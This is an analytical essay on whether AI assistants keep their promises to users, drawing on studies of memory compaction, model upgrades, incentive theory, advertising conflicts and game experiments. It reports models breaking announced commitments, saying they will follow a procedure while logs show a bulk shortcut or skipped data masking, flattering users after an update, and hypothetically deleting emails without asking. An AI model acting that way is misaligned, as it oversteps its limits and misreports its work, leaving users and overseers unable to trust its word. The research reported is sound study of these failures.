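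The user in that test never asks for a reminder, so the assistant has made no promise. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the user does ask for one, which is much closer to a promise. On tasks like the one with the cello, asking raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 57% to 100%. In conversations of 40,000 tokens the rate was 81%, and it fell to 41% if the user made another request just as the reminder was due. Busy users are therefore more likely not to get a reminder, and they are probably the ones who need it most.

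Saving the information in a memory system didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1 scored 60% overall with the whole conversation in its context window, but only 41–53% with three systems that stored the conversation and looked up whatever resembled the user's latest message. "I've arrived" doesn't resemble a note about a cello, so the search often missed the note. A fourth system, which always kept the most important facts in the window, scored 62%. So a promise in an assistant's saved memories is much more useful if the software shows it to the model every time than if it has to be found first.

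Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, test delayed intentions over a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step the agent has to continue an everyday activity, such as making breakfast, and decide whether any of its tasks is due. There are 81 scored tasks, for example taking medication at 9 pm or booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some of them depend on an event days after the instruction, and others get cancelled or rescheduled along the way. The score penalises both forgetting and acting at the wrong time:

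F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of due tasks the agent carried out, FP is the number of actions it took when they weren't due, and FN is the number of due tasks it missed.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups. The models scored highest, averaging 65.1%, when the agent could switch on periodic nudges to check the clock, its messages and other sources. The abstract gives this figure as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent, but the results tables show that it is the average over all eight models and that GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%. In every set-up, the models completed at most 50.0% of the tasks carried over from an earlier day and at most 47.2% of those that had changed. Automatic nudges every 30 minutes gave the best result on changed tasks, but led to more than twice as many wrongly timed actions as no nudges.

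With a scheduled task, the assistant doesn't have to keep track of the time, so the Friday cancellation is easier than most PM-Bench tasks as long as nothing changes. But the streaming service might email on Wednesday to say it has extended the trial by a week, or the user might mention that the shows are worth paying for. The assistant would then have to connect this to the task it set up on Monday, and the PM-Bench results suggest that it may well fail to do so.

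Later work has improved on these scores. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps a list of pending intentions with their conditions, compares each new event with the list, and removes an intention once the agent has acted on it or the user has withdrawn it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.0% on PM-Bench with this system, compared with 72.7% with the best alternative and 52.2% with no memory system. In one example, the user planned a call to an insurance company and then cancelled the plan. Two other memory systems proposed the call too early, and one of them proposed it again after the cancellation.

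Some of the gain may come from help that a real assistant wouldn't get, because the Claude models received feedback from the benchmark's scoring after each simulated day. GPT-4o had no such feedback on PM-Bench and still improved from 47.8% to 70.1%. Recognising that an intention is due seems to be harder than storing it. When the researchers discarded the pending intentions at each new event, Sonnet's score fell by only about two points, presumably because it could still see the earlier conversation. Even with the full system, Sonnet missed about a quarter of the tasks. The best models of late 2026 are newer than any tested here and may do better. All the PM-Bench scores also come from a single simulated week.

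### When the model changes

A saved promise is text, and its effect depends on the model that reads it. If the company replaces or retrains the model, or rewrites the system prompt, the assistant may behave differently even though its memory file hasn't changed.

TriggerBench gives an idea of how large the difference can be by testing several generations of OpenAI's models on the same conversations. The table shows how often each model gave a reminder the user needed, and how often it correctly said nothing because the problem had already gone away.

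| Model | Gave a needed reminder | Stayed silent when no reminder was needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, without extended reasoning | 90% | 43% |

A user whose assistant moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 would get many more of the reminders they needed, but also many more unnecessary ones about things they had already dealt with. Whether that is an improvement depends on the promise, because an unnecessary reminder is a nuisance, while carrying out a cancelled instruction can do real damage.

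Newer models aren't better at everything. In the software-rebuilding task described above, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules from each summary, while the later GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76. But in the plainest set-up on PM-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9%. With optional nudges, GPT-5.4 did better, scoring 79.1% to GPT-5.3-Codex's 76.6%. These are single runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex is a specialised coding model, so a gap of a few points means little. Still, the results suggest that users can't assume an upgrade will preserve a particular habit.

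A company can also change an assistant's behaviour without changing the model that talks to the user. Chen had three models write summaries for one another. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The difference is large, though there were only 15 runs in each case. A company that switched summarisers to save money could therefore weaken an assistant's promises while the name of the model stayed the same. The instructions to the summariser matter too. Wang and colleagues gave the same model two summarising prompts, and in sessions with few user messages one prompt kept about 14.5 percentage points more of the rules than the other.

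A model's weights can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more flattering. Within days the company revised the system prompt to limit the problem and then restored the earlier version. It later said its pre-release tests hadn't specifically tracked flattery. Over about a week, a ChatGPT user dealt with several systems that behaved differently, all called GPT-4o and all able to draw on the same saved memories.

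### Assistants that learn from use

Continual learning, which means updating a model's weights from experience after its release, would make such changes routine. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't do this for individual users. Their memories of each user are stored outside the weights.

Some products do update a shared model from use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in September 2025 that it trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions and released new versions several times a day. Autocomplete doesn't make promises, but an assistant trained the same way could change several times between Monday and Friday, and nobody would announce each change to its users.

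Retraining can also change behaviour far from the subject of the training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This training data was deliberately bad, and ordinary feedback from users is much milder, but the result shows that a developer can't check a weight update just by testing the skill it was meant to improve.

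### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users had grown attached to the older model and objected. Within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that users would get plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Users got 15 days' notice, which was much better than in August, when they got none. It is hard to say whether that was plenty, because Altman hadn't named a period. In the six-part form from the first section, the promise had a debtor, a creditor and an action, but its time window was vague enough to fit almost any date.

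Fifteen days' notice is enough for a promise due on Friday but of little use for a reminder due in six months. A user who asked for one in December wouldn't have known in time that a different model would have to deliver it. Most users also don't keep a list of what their assistant has promised, so they may not know what to check when the notice arrives.

### What can keep a promise in force

The best-tested remedy for compaction is to store rules outside the text being compacted. Chen's version, constraint pinning, puts the exact wording of each rule back into the context window after every compaction. This cut violations from 30% to 0% across the seven models and added about 47 tokens. In a separate test, the agents completed 99% of the permitted actions, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

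Wang and colleagues automated finding the rules. A small model reads each message from the user and adds any rule it finds to a register, which the software attaches to every new summary. The register kept 90–95% of the rules, and agents given the register followed the rules in 93–96% of test questions. But the small model reads only what the user writes. If the agent says "I won't delete anything without asking" and the user replies "thanks", the promise won't be added to the register. A version for promises would have to read the agent's messages as well, which would make it similar to the commitment ledger discussed in a later section.

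The system prompt is another safe place for the rule, because compaction normally doesn't change it. When Chen put the rule there, compaction didn't increase violations. It increased them by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 points when it was in a memory entry that the agent had loaded into the conversation. Consumers therefore can't rely on a rule just because it appears on an assistant's memory page. The software also has to reload the rule after each compaction.

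Keeping a promise's wording doesn't protect against a change of model. Developers can partly protect themselves by pinning a version, which means requesting a fixed release by its dated name. Salle and colleagues did this in their tests, using "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05". Pinning works only until the company retires that release, and it doesn't prevent changes to the summariser, the tools or the operator's instructions. Consumers usually choose from a menu of undated names, and the model behind such a name can change, as GPT-4o did in its April 2025 update.

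A regression test checks that a new version still does what the old one did. An operator could test promises this way before switching versions, by running both versions on past cases that include the promise, the conversation that followed and the moment when it fell due. The cases have to include the compactions and unrelated requests in between, because promises tend to get lost there.

Ordinary benchmarks won't detect the problem, because an agent can finish a task well even when its context no longer includes what it promised not to do. Salle and colleagues found that the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed with the number of compactions, although rules kept disappearing from the summaries.

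Such a test also needs to be large. As a rule of thumb, an operator who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that an assistant breaks the promise about email less than once in 1,000 steps would therefore take about 3,000 steps without a lapse. A company with millions of users has the resources for a test of that size, but someone who runs an agent on a Mac mini does not.

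Advance notice costs the company much less, and it lets users confirm the promises they care about or make other arrangements. A list of the promises the agent has yet to keep would make the notice more useful, because the user could ask the new model to restate each one and could correct any misunderstanding before it did harm.

The Friday cancellation needs few of these measures. A scheduled task stores the instruction outside Monday's conversation, and a change of model in the four days before it runs is possible but unlikely. The promise about email is at greater risk, because it has to last through every compaction and update for as long as the assistant can open the mailbox. The user can shorten that period by revoking the assistant's access once the trial is cancelled.

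## When is it in the promiser's interest to keep its word?

If the assistant can cancel the trial on Friday and still has access to its promise, whether it does so depends on its motives. Self-interest gives people and companies much of their motive to keep promises to each other. For example, a plumber who wants more work from a customer turns up on time. Economists have worked out when self-interest is strong enough to rely on, but their conditions are awkward to apply to an AI agent because the agent makes the promise and a company bears the loss if it is broken.

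### Agreements without an enforcer

A promise is most useful when the promiser may later have a reason to break it. The promiser can make such a promise believable by accepting a penalty for breaking it. Companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, for example, because few people would lend money to a borrower they couldn't sue. A later section covers restraints of this kind. A promise can also be believable because the relationship is worth more to the promiser than anything it would gain by breaking its word.

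Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied agreements that rest only on the parties' own interests. Each party stays unless the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of carrying on. No outsider decides whether someone has broken the terms or awards damages. Telser (1987), in a chapter also called *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, adds that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement after discovering the violation, and that nobody rules on whether the violation was wilful or accidental. This describes a consumer and an assistant quite well. A user who finds a subscription charge on Friday evening can't tell whether the assistant forgot or the company had cut its computing budget, and in practice the remedy in either case is to stop using the assistant.

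Economists call an informal agreement a relational contract when the parties keep it because they value their future dealings. A typical example is an employer's promise of a bonus for work whose quality no court could assess. The employer can credibly promise a bonus only up to what the relationship is worth to it, since it would rather lose the employee than pay more.

### The basic condition

Let G be the one-off gain from breaking a promise, and V the profit that the relationship brings the promiser in each period while it lasts. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a dollar in the next period is worth today, allowing for the chance that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason. If the user discovers the breach and leaves, the promiser loses δV next period, δ²V in the one after, and so on. These losses add up to δV/(1−δ). If the user discovers the breach with probability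 p, keeping the promise pays when

G ≤ pδV/(1−δ)

Suppose a subscription earns the company $2 of profit a month and δ is 0.95. The future of the relationship is then worth 0.95 × 2 / 0.05 = $38 to the company. If the user is certain to find out, the company gains from breaking a promise only if keeping it would cost more than $38. If the user finds out one time in five, that threshold drops to $7.60.

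Cancelling a free trial costs the AI company perhaps a few cents of computing. Even if skipping it saved ten cents, keeping the promise would be more profitable unless the user's chance of noticing were below about 0.3%. On these figures, assistants that fail at such tasks are almost certainly not failing because somebody calculated that it was worthwhile.

The company must decide how much to spend on reliability for all its users. Suppose each user relies on one promise a month, better software would cut the failure rate from 20% to 5%, and one failure in five makes the user leave. The improvement is then worth 0.15 × 0.2 × $38 = $1.14 per user per month. If only one failure in fifty makes the user leave, it is worth 11 cents, and the company might reasonably spend the money on something else.

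### Future profit as a bond

V stands for profit, which may be far smaller than the subscription price. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows why this matters by modelling firms whose product buyers can't fully judge before they pay. It assumes that buyers freely tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses all of them. Even then, if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good product, every firm cheats, because it has no future profit to lose. Buyers who expect this will pay only for the lowest quality, so they avoid being cheated but can't get the better product. The equivalent for an assistant is a user who asks for a reminder but also sets an alarm because they don't trust the assistant to remind them.

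Klein and Leffler's solution is to set the price far enough above cost that a firm would lose more in future extra profit than it would gain by cheating once. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because their customers had to trust them with precious metals. Firms that compete for this extra profit may spend it on things worthless outside the business, such as advertising a brand. Such spending is a sign that a firm expects to keep its promises, since it would lose the investment if its customers left.

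By this reasoning, a company has very little reason to keep its word to a user whose $20 subscription costs $19.90 to serve, because with δ still at 0.95 the relationship is worth $1.90. It may have even less to lose by disappointing a free user. OpenAI's advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year at the end of August, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), and the company counted more than 1.2 billion weekly users in its October announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. That is about 7 cents per user per month, which would make the relationship worth roughly $1.30 before costs. This is a crude estimate, because many of those users pay for plans without ads or live in places where ChatGPT doesn't show them, and some free users will later subscribe.

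### Promises that stop being optimal

An assistant that wanted only what was best for its user could still break its promises if it had no incentive to keep them. Kydland and Prescott (1977) show why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They call a policy consistent if the decision in each period is the best one available, given what has already happened and that the planner will choose in the same way later. Such a policy can produce worse results than a fixed rule, even when everyone agrees on the goal and the planner looks far ahead.

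Their simplest example is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people believed that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build, and the government has to pay for the dams.

In their two-period model, people anticipate the planner's later decision, π₂, so it affects what they do at the start, x₁. The best plan takes this effect, ∂x₁/∂π₂, into account. But when the time comes to carry out π₂, x₁ can no longer change, so a planner who works out the best decision afresh leaves the effect out. This difference between the best plan to announce and the best action to take later is called time inconsistency.

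The promise about email has the same structure. On Monday the user hands over the mailbox because the assistant says it will ask before deleting anything. On Wednesday the assistant finds 400 old newsletters while the user is in a meeting. Asking would interrupt the user, who would probably want the newsletters gone, so an assistant that does what seems best at each moment deletes them. A user who had foreseen this would not have handed over the mailbox, and both would have been worse off. To be worth trusting with the mailbox, the assistant has to treat its promise as a reason in itself. Better judgement about what would help right now doesn't provide that reason, and a more capable assistant might break its promises more often because it is more confident in its judgement.

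Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it freely, but a government that allowed this would discourage future inventors. Similarly, once users have built their routines around a company's model, withdrawing it may look like the company's best decision, even though users adopted the model on the understanding that it would stay available. The company has a reason to keep the model available only if it expects to need users' confidence again.

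### When the condition fails

The table applies the $2 example to less favourable circumstances. With n months left after the breach, the profit at risk is δV(1−δⁿ)/(1−δ).

| Situation | Largest gain that the lost profit outweighs |
|---|---|
| No end in sight, user always finds out | $38.00 |
| No end in sight, user finds out one time in five | $7.60 |
| Twelve months left, user always finds out | $17.47 |
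| Three months left, user always finds out | $5.42 |
| Final month | $0 |

A known final period is worse for credibility than these figures suggest. In the last month the promiser has no future cooperation to lose, so it breaks its promises. The other party foresees this and will stop cooperating in the last month whatever happened before. Keeping a promise in the second-to-last month therefore earns nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. *Time Flies*, by Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris, gives an example in which each party earns 4 per round while both cooperate, a cheat earns 5 once, and both earn 1 per round from then on. If there is no final round, cooperation can last whenever δ is above 1/4. (The condition above gives the same threshold, with G = 1, V = 3 and p = 1.) Cooperation can't start if the final round is known, but it becomes possible again if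 nobody knows which round will be the last.

People in long relationships with a fixed end don't usually behave this badly, and *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) offers one explanation. If the parties don't pursue very small gains, a long enough relationship can give them nearly everything full cooperation would. The risk of broken promises is then concentrated near the end.

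When OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before withdrawing GPT-4o, it still had a reason to keep its word to most subscribers, because it expected them to move to newer models and could still lose them. The notice was a final period only for users who had decided to leave with GPT-4o, since the company would earn nothing more from them unless it changed their minds. The likely result is neglect, because a company has little reason to fix a fault in a model that it will withdraw in two weeks. A user who has cancelled a subscription but paid until the end of the month is in a similar position, and should probably not give the assistant anything important to do in the last few days.

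The condition can also fail when the stakes rise suddenly. Suppose an assistant has reliably delivered reminders for a year, and the user now asks it to book the best-value hotels for a $3,000 holiday. If a hotel group pays the operator 5% commission, steering the booking to that group earns the operator $150, about four times what the relationship is worth. The user can infer very little about this promise from the year of reminders, because keeping those smaller promises was in the operator's interest. The user can partly address this by dividing a large task into steps and approving each one, so that the operator can't gain more from any single step than the relationship is worth. This works for a holiday with several bookings, but not for tasks that can't be divided, such as a single bank transfer.

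Finally, the user may not notice a broken promise. A missed cancellation shows up on a bank statement, but a deleted email may go unmissed for years, and a biased hotel recommendation looks like any other. Even the company may not be able to tell. Platforms typically compare two versions of a product by how many customers buy. *TourMart* (2026), which examines AI travel agents, points out that this can't distinguish a better match from a successful push towards a worse hotel with a higher commission, because both count as a sale. A company that sincerely wanted its assistant to keep the promise of best value could therefore break it for months and see only good results.

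### Whose payoffs are these?

In all these calculations, the company loses V and the model loses nothing. The company's motive can affect what happens on Friday only if somebody has already built it into the model's training, the agent's instructions or the software around them.

That takes several steps, and the company's motive can lose its effect at any of them. Users have to notice that promises are being broken. Their complaints or cancellations have to show up in something the company measures, and the company has to trace them to the right cause and make a change that works.

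A user may also rate a promise before it falls due. On Monday, "I'll cancel it on Friday" sounds helpful, and by Friday the user may have no conversation open in which to complain. A company that trained its model mainly on immediate ratings would reward it for making promises, with little effect on whether it kept them. This may partly explain why the small models described earlier so readily said "I'll remember" when they had no memory, but no experiment has tested this.

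The gap between the company's incentives and the model's behaviour can also help the user. If training has given a model a firm habit of keeping its word, that habit is just as strong when the subscription ends next week or a commission is on offer. The theory of self-enforcing agreements assumes that each party recalculates its interest at every step, and Klein and Leffler explicitly assume managers who place no value on honesty in itself. A model need not recalculate in this way, but the user then depends on a habit that the company installed and can change.

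### When the provider and the user want different things

How far a company's interests overlap with its users' depends on how it makes money. According to *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026), the two share an interest in the system serving the user well enough to keep them engaged. V measures only this shared interest, which doesn't extend to serving the user better than engagement requires. It gives the company a reason to keep a promise to cancel a rival's free trial, but not a promise to end the conversation at 11 pm so that the user gets some sleep, because breaking that promise produces more of the engagement the company wants.

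*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) treats the developer as having a conflict of interest in the legal sense, like a trustee who stands to gain from a client's loss. The developer has a commercial interest in engagement and also controls the training, persona and memory that determine how the assistant responds. On this view, correcting a particular bad habit leaves the conflict in place, because the same developer will make the next decision under the same pressure. That seems right about the developer's motives, though users would still benefit from the correction.

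Advertising makes the conflict sharper. OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 on its free tier and the cheap Go plan, and by October it had made them available in 89 countries. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that this will always be true. The company itself makes this promise, so the condition applies directly. A user has almost no way of knowing whether an answer would have been different without the advertiser, so p is low, while G grows with the advertising business. But if a breach did come to light, the company could lose many paying subscribers as well as the user it misled.

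There is better evidence for this promise than the company's word. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI selects ads in a system that runs separately from the one that writes the replies, so breaking the promise would require re-engineering the product. OpenAI also reported in March that ads had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but this is much weaker evidence, because those measures would also stay level if the answers were biased in ways that users couldn't detect. The company has been more careful with other promises. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, it said it would always offer a plan without ads but left open whether other paid plans would get them.

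*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) analyses how a monopoly provider would combine ads and subscriptions. Advertising can make a model less helpful to the user than it could be, for example when a sponsored comparison favours a product that fits the user less well. The abilities that make the model useful also make its advertising more valuable, so the provider's temptation to advertise at the user's expense doesn't go away as models improve. The analysis assumes that the provider sticks to the plans it announces, each with a fixed quality, price and amount of advertising, but a user deciding whether to believe a provider's promises can't take that for granted.

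Agents that buy things can act on such a bias without showing the user the alternatives. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) discuss Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other retailers' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect what it recommends. *Designing Loyalty* argues that Amazon has a reason to make the agent favour Amazon and that customers couldn't tell if it did, though the paper doesn't show that this happens. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that disclosure would solve the problem, since it helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to.

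Users can sometimes correct an agent's bias themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models for a bias towards sponsored products and found that a thirty-token instruction from the user removed it in every one. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that still calls for policy, because educating users doesn't solve it. The instruction is useful to users who suspect a bias and know what to type. But the result also shows that a short instruction can change whose interests an agent serves, and operators can write instructions too.

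Even without an advertiser, a company may have a financial reason to make changes that break its assistant's promises, because they could cut its costs. OpenAI's computing in 2025 cost an estimated $9 billion or more, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, so a saving of 1% would be worth about $90 million a year. If each subscriber is worth $38, an invented figure, the company would have to lose nearly 2.4 million subscribers to cancel out one year of that saving. One way to save money would be to use a cheaper model to summarise long conversations, but Chen's experiment suggests that this could make an assistant break more of its rules. The people who approved such a change could do so without thinking of it as breaking a promise.

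### Does memory make promises self-enforcing?

One questionable argument is that persistent memory is enough to give an assistant a reason to keep its promises. An assistant that forgets everything treats each conversation as the first and last, so neither side can reward or punish what the other did before. With memory, the argument goes, the assistant and the user have a continuing relationship in which keeping promises is worthwhile.

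An assistant has a motive to keep its promises if the user might find out about a broken one and leave. That motive depends on the user's memory rather than the assistant's, because the user can remember that the assistant failed to cancel a trial subscription even if the assistant can't. Giving the assistant memory adds a record of the user's conduct, such as which invoices they paid late or how often they changed their mind, which could help it decide whether to rely on the user's promises. Memory also helps the assistant keep its own promises by preserving what it said, but it doesn't strengthen the motive to keep them.

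Memory could even weaken the motive to keep promises. An assistant that remembers how its user behaves can learn that this user never checks whether a task was done. For that user, p would be close to zero, and a company that cared only about profit could put its effort into users who do check. There is no sign that any provider does this deliberately, but a system trained on user complaints might come to do it anyway, because users who don't check are unlikely to notice a broken promise and complain.

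The argument for memory is partly right. An assistant that knows the user's projects and preferences is more useful, so the user is likely to stay longer and pay more, which raises both V and δ. With advertising, memory may also make each user more valuable to the company. OpenAI's page on ads lists past chats and memory among the things that influence which ads a user sees, though users can turn this off. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that the ads draw on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories, so it is unclear how much memory currently contributes.

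The same accumulated memory makes it harder for the user to leave. A new assistant won't know that the user is allergic to shellfish or how they like their reports written until they teach it. Copying over the old assistant's memory only partly helps, because the summary that ChatGPT shows its users is incomplete. A user who leaves also gives up everything the assistant has yet to deliver, which may include a dozen pending reminders if they are leaving in anger over one it missed.

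To include this in the condition, we can split p into the chance that the user notices a breach and the chance that a user who notices will leave. Suppose a new user notices half of all breaches and would leave after 80% of those. Then p is 0.4, and with V at $2 the limit on G is $15.20. Two years later the assistant is more useful and V has risen to $3, but the user would now leave after only 20% of the breaches they notice. That lowers p to 0.1 and the limit to 0.1 × 0.95 × 3 / 0.05 = $5.70, although the company would now lose more if the user left. Even if the user's loyalty also raised δ to 0.97, the limit would be only $9.70.

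These figures are invented, and the result could go the other way if memory raised V a lot and leaving stayed easy. The company partly controls how easy it is to leave, because it decides whether users can take their memories and pending tasks to a competitor in a usable form. Users can partly protect themselves by keeping important information and deadlines somewhere the assistant doesn't control, such as an ordinary calendar. This makes the assistant somewhat less convenient but makes a missed deadline easier to notice.

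## Do current agents keep promises they could keep, and can users tell?

If the assistant can do what it promised and the promise is still in its context, the remaining uncertainty is P(chooses), the chance that it then acts on the promise. The ideal experiment would have an agent make a promise to a user, give it a reason to break that promise and watch what it does. The published evidence comes from similar situations: announcements that models make to other players in games, procedures they agree to follow, and reports on work they have accepted. Tang and colleagues distinguish failures to keep a feasible promise from empty commitments, which are already defective when the agent makes them.

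### Announcements in games

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six classic economic games. In one, each player takes up to five fish from a shared lake, and if the total exceeds three fish per player, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Each model received a prompt with what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then chose its action in private. The announcements were cheap talk, meaning that they were not binding and did not directly affect the payoffs. On average, the models' actions differed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases.

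The researchers assigned these announcements instead of letting the models make their own, and went through every combination so that all nine models had the same incentives to break them. Each game lasted a single round, so a player that broke its word had no future cooperation to lose. The researchers also instructed each model to maximise its payout and never asked it to keep its word. Under these conditions, the theory of self-enforcing agreements predicts that a self-interested player will ignore its announcement whenever doing so increases its payout.

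We can calculate how often a player would break its word if it took no notice of its own announcement. Three of the games offer two actions and the other three offer six. Whatever such a player chooses, its choice will match the assigned announcement in one case out of two or one case out of six. Averaged over the games, it breaks its word in

½ × 1/2 + ½ × 5/6 = 2/3

of cases. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7%, exactly what this predicts, and GPT-5's was 63.9%. Only Qwen3-30B, at 29.4%, was far below it. So the 56.6% mostly shows that an announcement somebody else had written carried little weight against an instruction to maximise payout. It is poor evidence that models look for opportunities to deceive.

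Many of the broken announcements also did no harm. In one case, the model announces that it will take two fish and two other players announce four each, a total of ten, which would destroy the lake. If the model takes one fish instead, the lake survives and everyone keeps their catch, but the study still counts this as a broken promise. The models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when doing so would help them without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would help them at the group's expense. The second rate is still high, and it is closer to what a user would worry about.

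Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements. About half didn't mention the announcement at all, though the share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. They conclude that the main problem is "unreflective payoff optimization" rather than deliberate deception. The explanations are weak evidence for this, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning and some providers filter what they show. But if they are right, a developer who searches a model's reasoning for talk of lying will miss many of its broken promises.

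In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played for ten rounds and made their own announcements. The agents wrote private plans, announced their actions and then acted. The table shows how often each model broke its announcements when all five agents used the same model.

| Model | Lowest rate in any game | Highest rate in any game |
|---|---|---|
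| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the games with the most breaches, over 90% of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan, so few were last-minute changes of mind. But a breach could still benefit everyone. In a game where five diners split a restaurant bill, Llama's agents typically announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all five better off than if they had done what they said.

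Repeated play made some agents more reliable. In the restaurant game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and 12–28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements throughout that game, and its rate rose from 10% to over 30% in a game where somebody has to volunteer for a burdensome job. The prospect of further rounds is therefore not enough to make these models keep their word. Each model's rate also varied widely, so a good record in one situation is weak evidence of how the model will behave in another.

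*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs* (2026) compared what agents in a sustainability game said they would do next with what they did. The two differed 44% of the time when the agents didn't have permission to lie and 65% of the time when they did. Some of these false statements were threats that the agents didn't carry out, which presumably didn't bother their opponents. Giving the agents a memory of their neighbours hardly changed the overall rate, a further reason to doubt that memory alone gives an agent a motive to keep its word.

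There is some evidence that exchanging non-binding messages makes agents more consistent. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open-weight models play ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. The models switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. They also cooperated more and earned more when they had messages.

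This study measured how steady the models were and didn't check whether their moves matched their messages. A model that promised to cooperate in every round and cheated in every round would count as perfectly steady. Much of the average improvement came from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, which switched over 90% of the time without messages. Irrelevant text steadied Falcon 3's next move about as much as a real message did. So a statement in the context may make a small model more consistent, but the study doesn't show that the model treats it as a promise.

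The promise about email is quite different from all of these games because the user has asked for restraint and nobody has told the assistant to maximise a payout. The compaction experiments described earlier are a closer match. In those experiments, agents that could still see the user's rule broke it in 0% to 13% of runs, depending on the test. So when an agent can still see a clear prohibition, P(chooses) is probably much nearer to 0.9 than to the 0.43 suggested by the one-round games.

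### Agreeing to one procedure and using another

Some promises are about how the agent will do a job. An assistant might say "I'll look at each email before I archive it". This might matter to the user because archiving every result of a search for newsletters could also archive a letter from a friend. Once the mailbox is tidy, the user can't easily tell which method the assistant used.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what models said about their procedure with the log of their tool calls. In the main test, the model was asked to open 50 files individually but also had a tool that could process them all at once. With the default wording, six models never followed the procedure across 60 sessions, although they usually said they would. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure but used the bulk tool.

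Compliance varied greatly between tasks.

| Procedure | Average of six models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% | 0% |
| Mask personal data before analysing it | 4% | 12% |
| Read three sources individually, then compare | 20% | 100% |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63% | 100% |
| Record a reason for every decision | 97% | 100% |

Shin's explanation is that companies train models on people's ratings of their replies, and the raters don't see the tool calls. Recording reasons makes a reply look more thorough, so training encourages it, while opening files individually takes longer and doesn't change how the reply looks. The explanation fits the table well, but the study didn't vary how the six models were trained, so it can't confirm the cause.

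Compliance also depends on the available tools. When Shin removed the bulk tool, average compliance across three models rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, but Llama 3.3 reached only 24%. Shortcut tools can't explain all the noncompliance, though, because the masking task had none and the models still skipped the masking in 96% of sessions.

The 0% figure probably understates how often agents comply when users give clear instructions. Shin describes the default wording only as "check these files", so it is hard to tell how clearly those prompts required individual reading. When the prompt explicitly prohibited reading in bulk, four of the six models complied 90–100% of the time, but GPT-4o never did and Llama 3.3 did only 10% of the time. In a separate test with the default wording, a single correction during the session fixed the behaviour in all 30 cases.

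These results also count against Shin's claim that the gap is inevitable for models trained only on text ratings. Shin proves that such ratings can't distinguish a model that follows the procedure from one that only says it does. To conclude that the model won't follow the procedure, Shin must also assume that training favours whatever takes less effort. That may often be true, but several models followed the procedure once the instruction was explicit.

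The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the assistants people use in late 2026. It will probably still help for users who care about the method to name the shortcut and prohibit it, and for operators to remove the tool that makes it possible.

### What the agent's own words reveal

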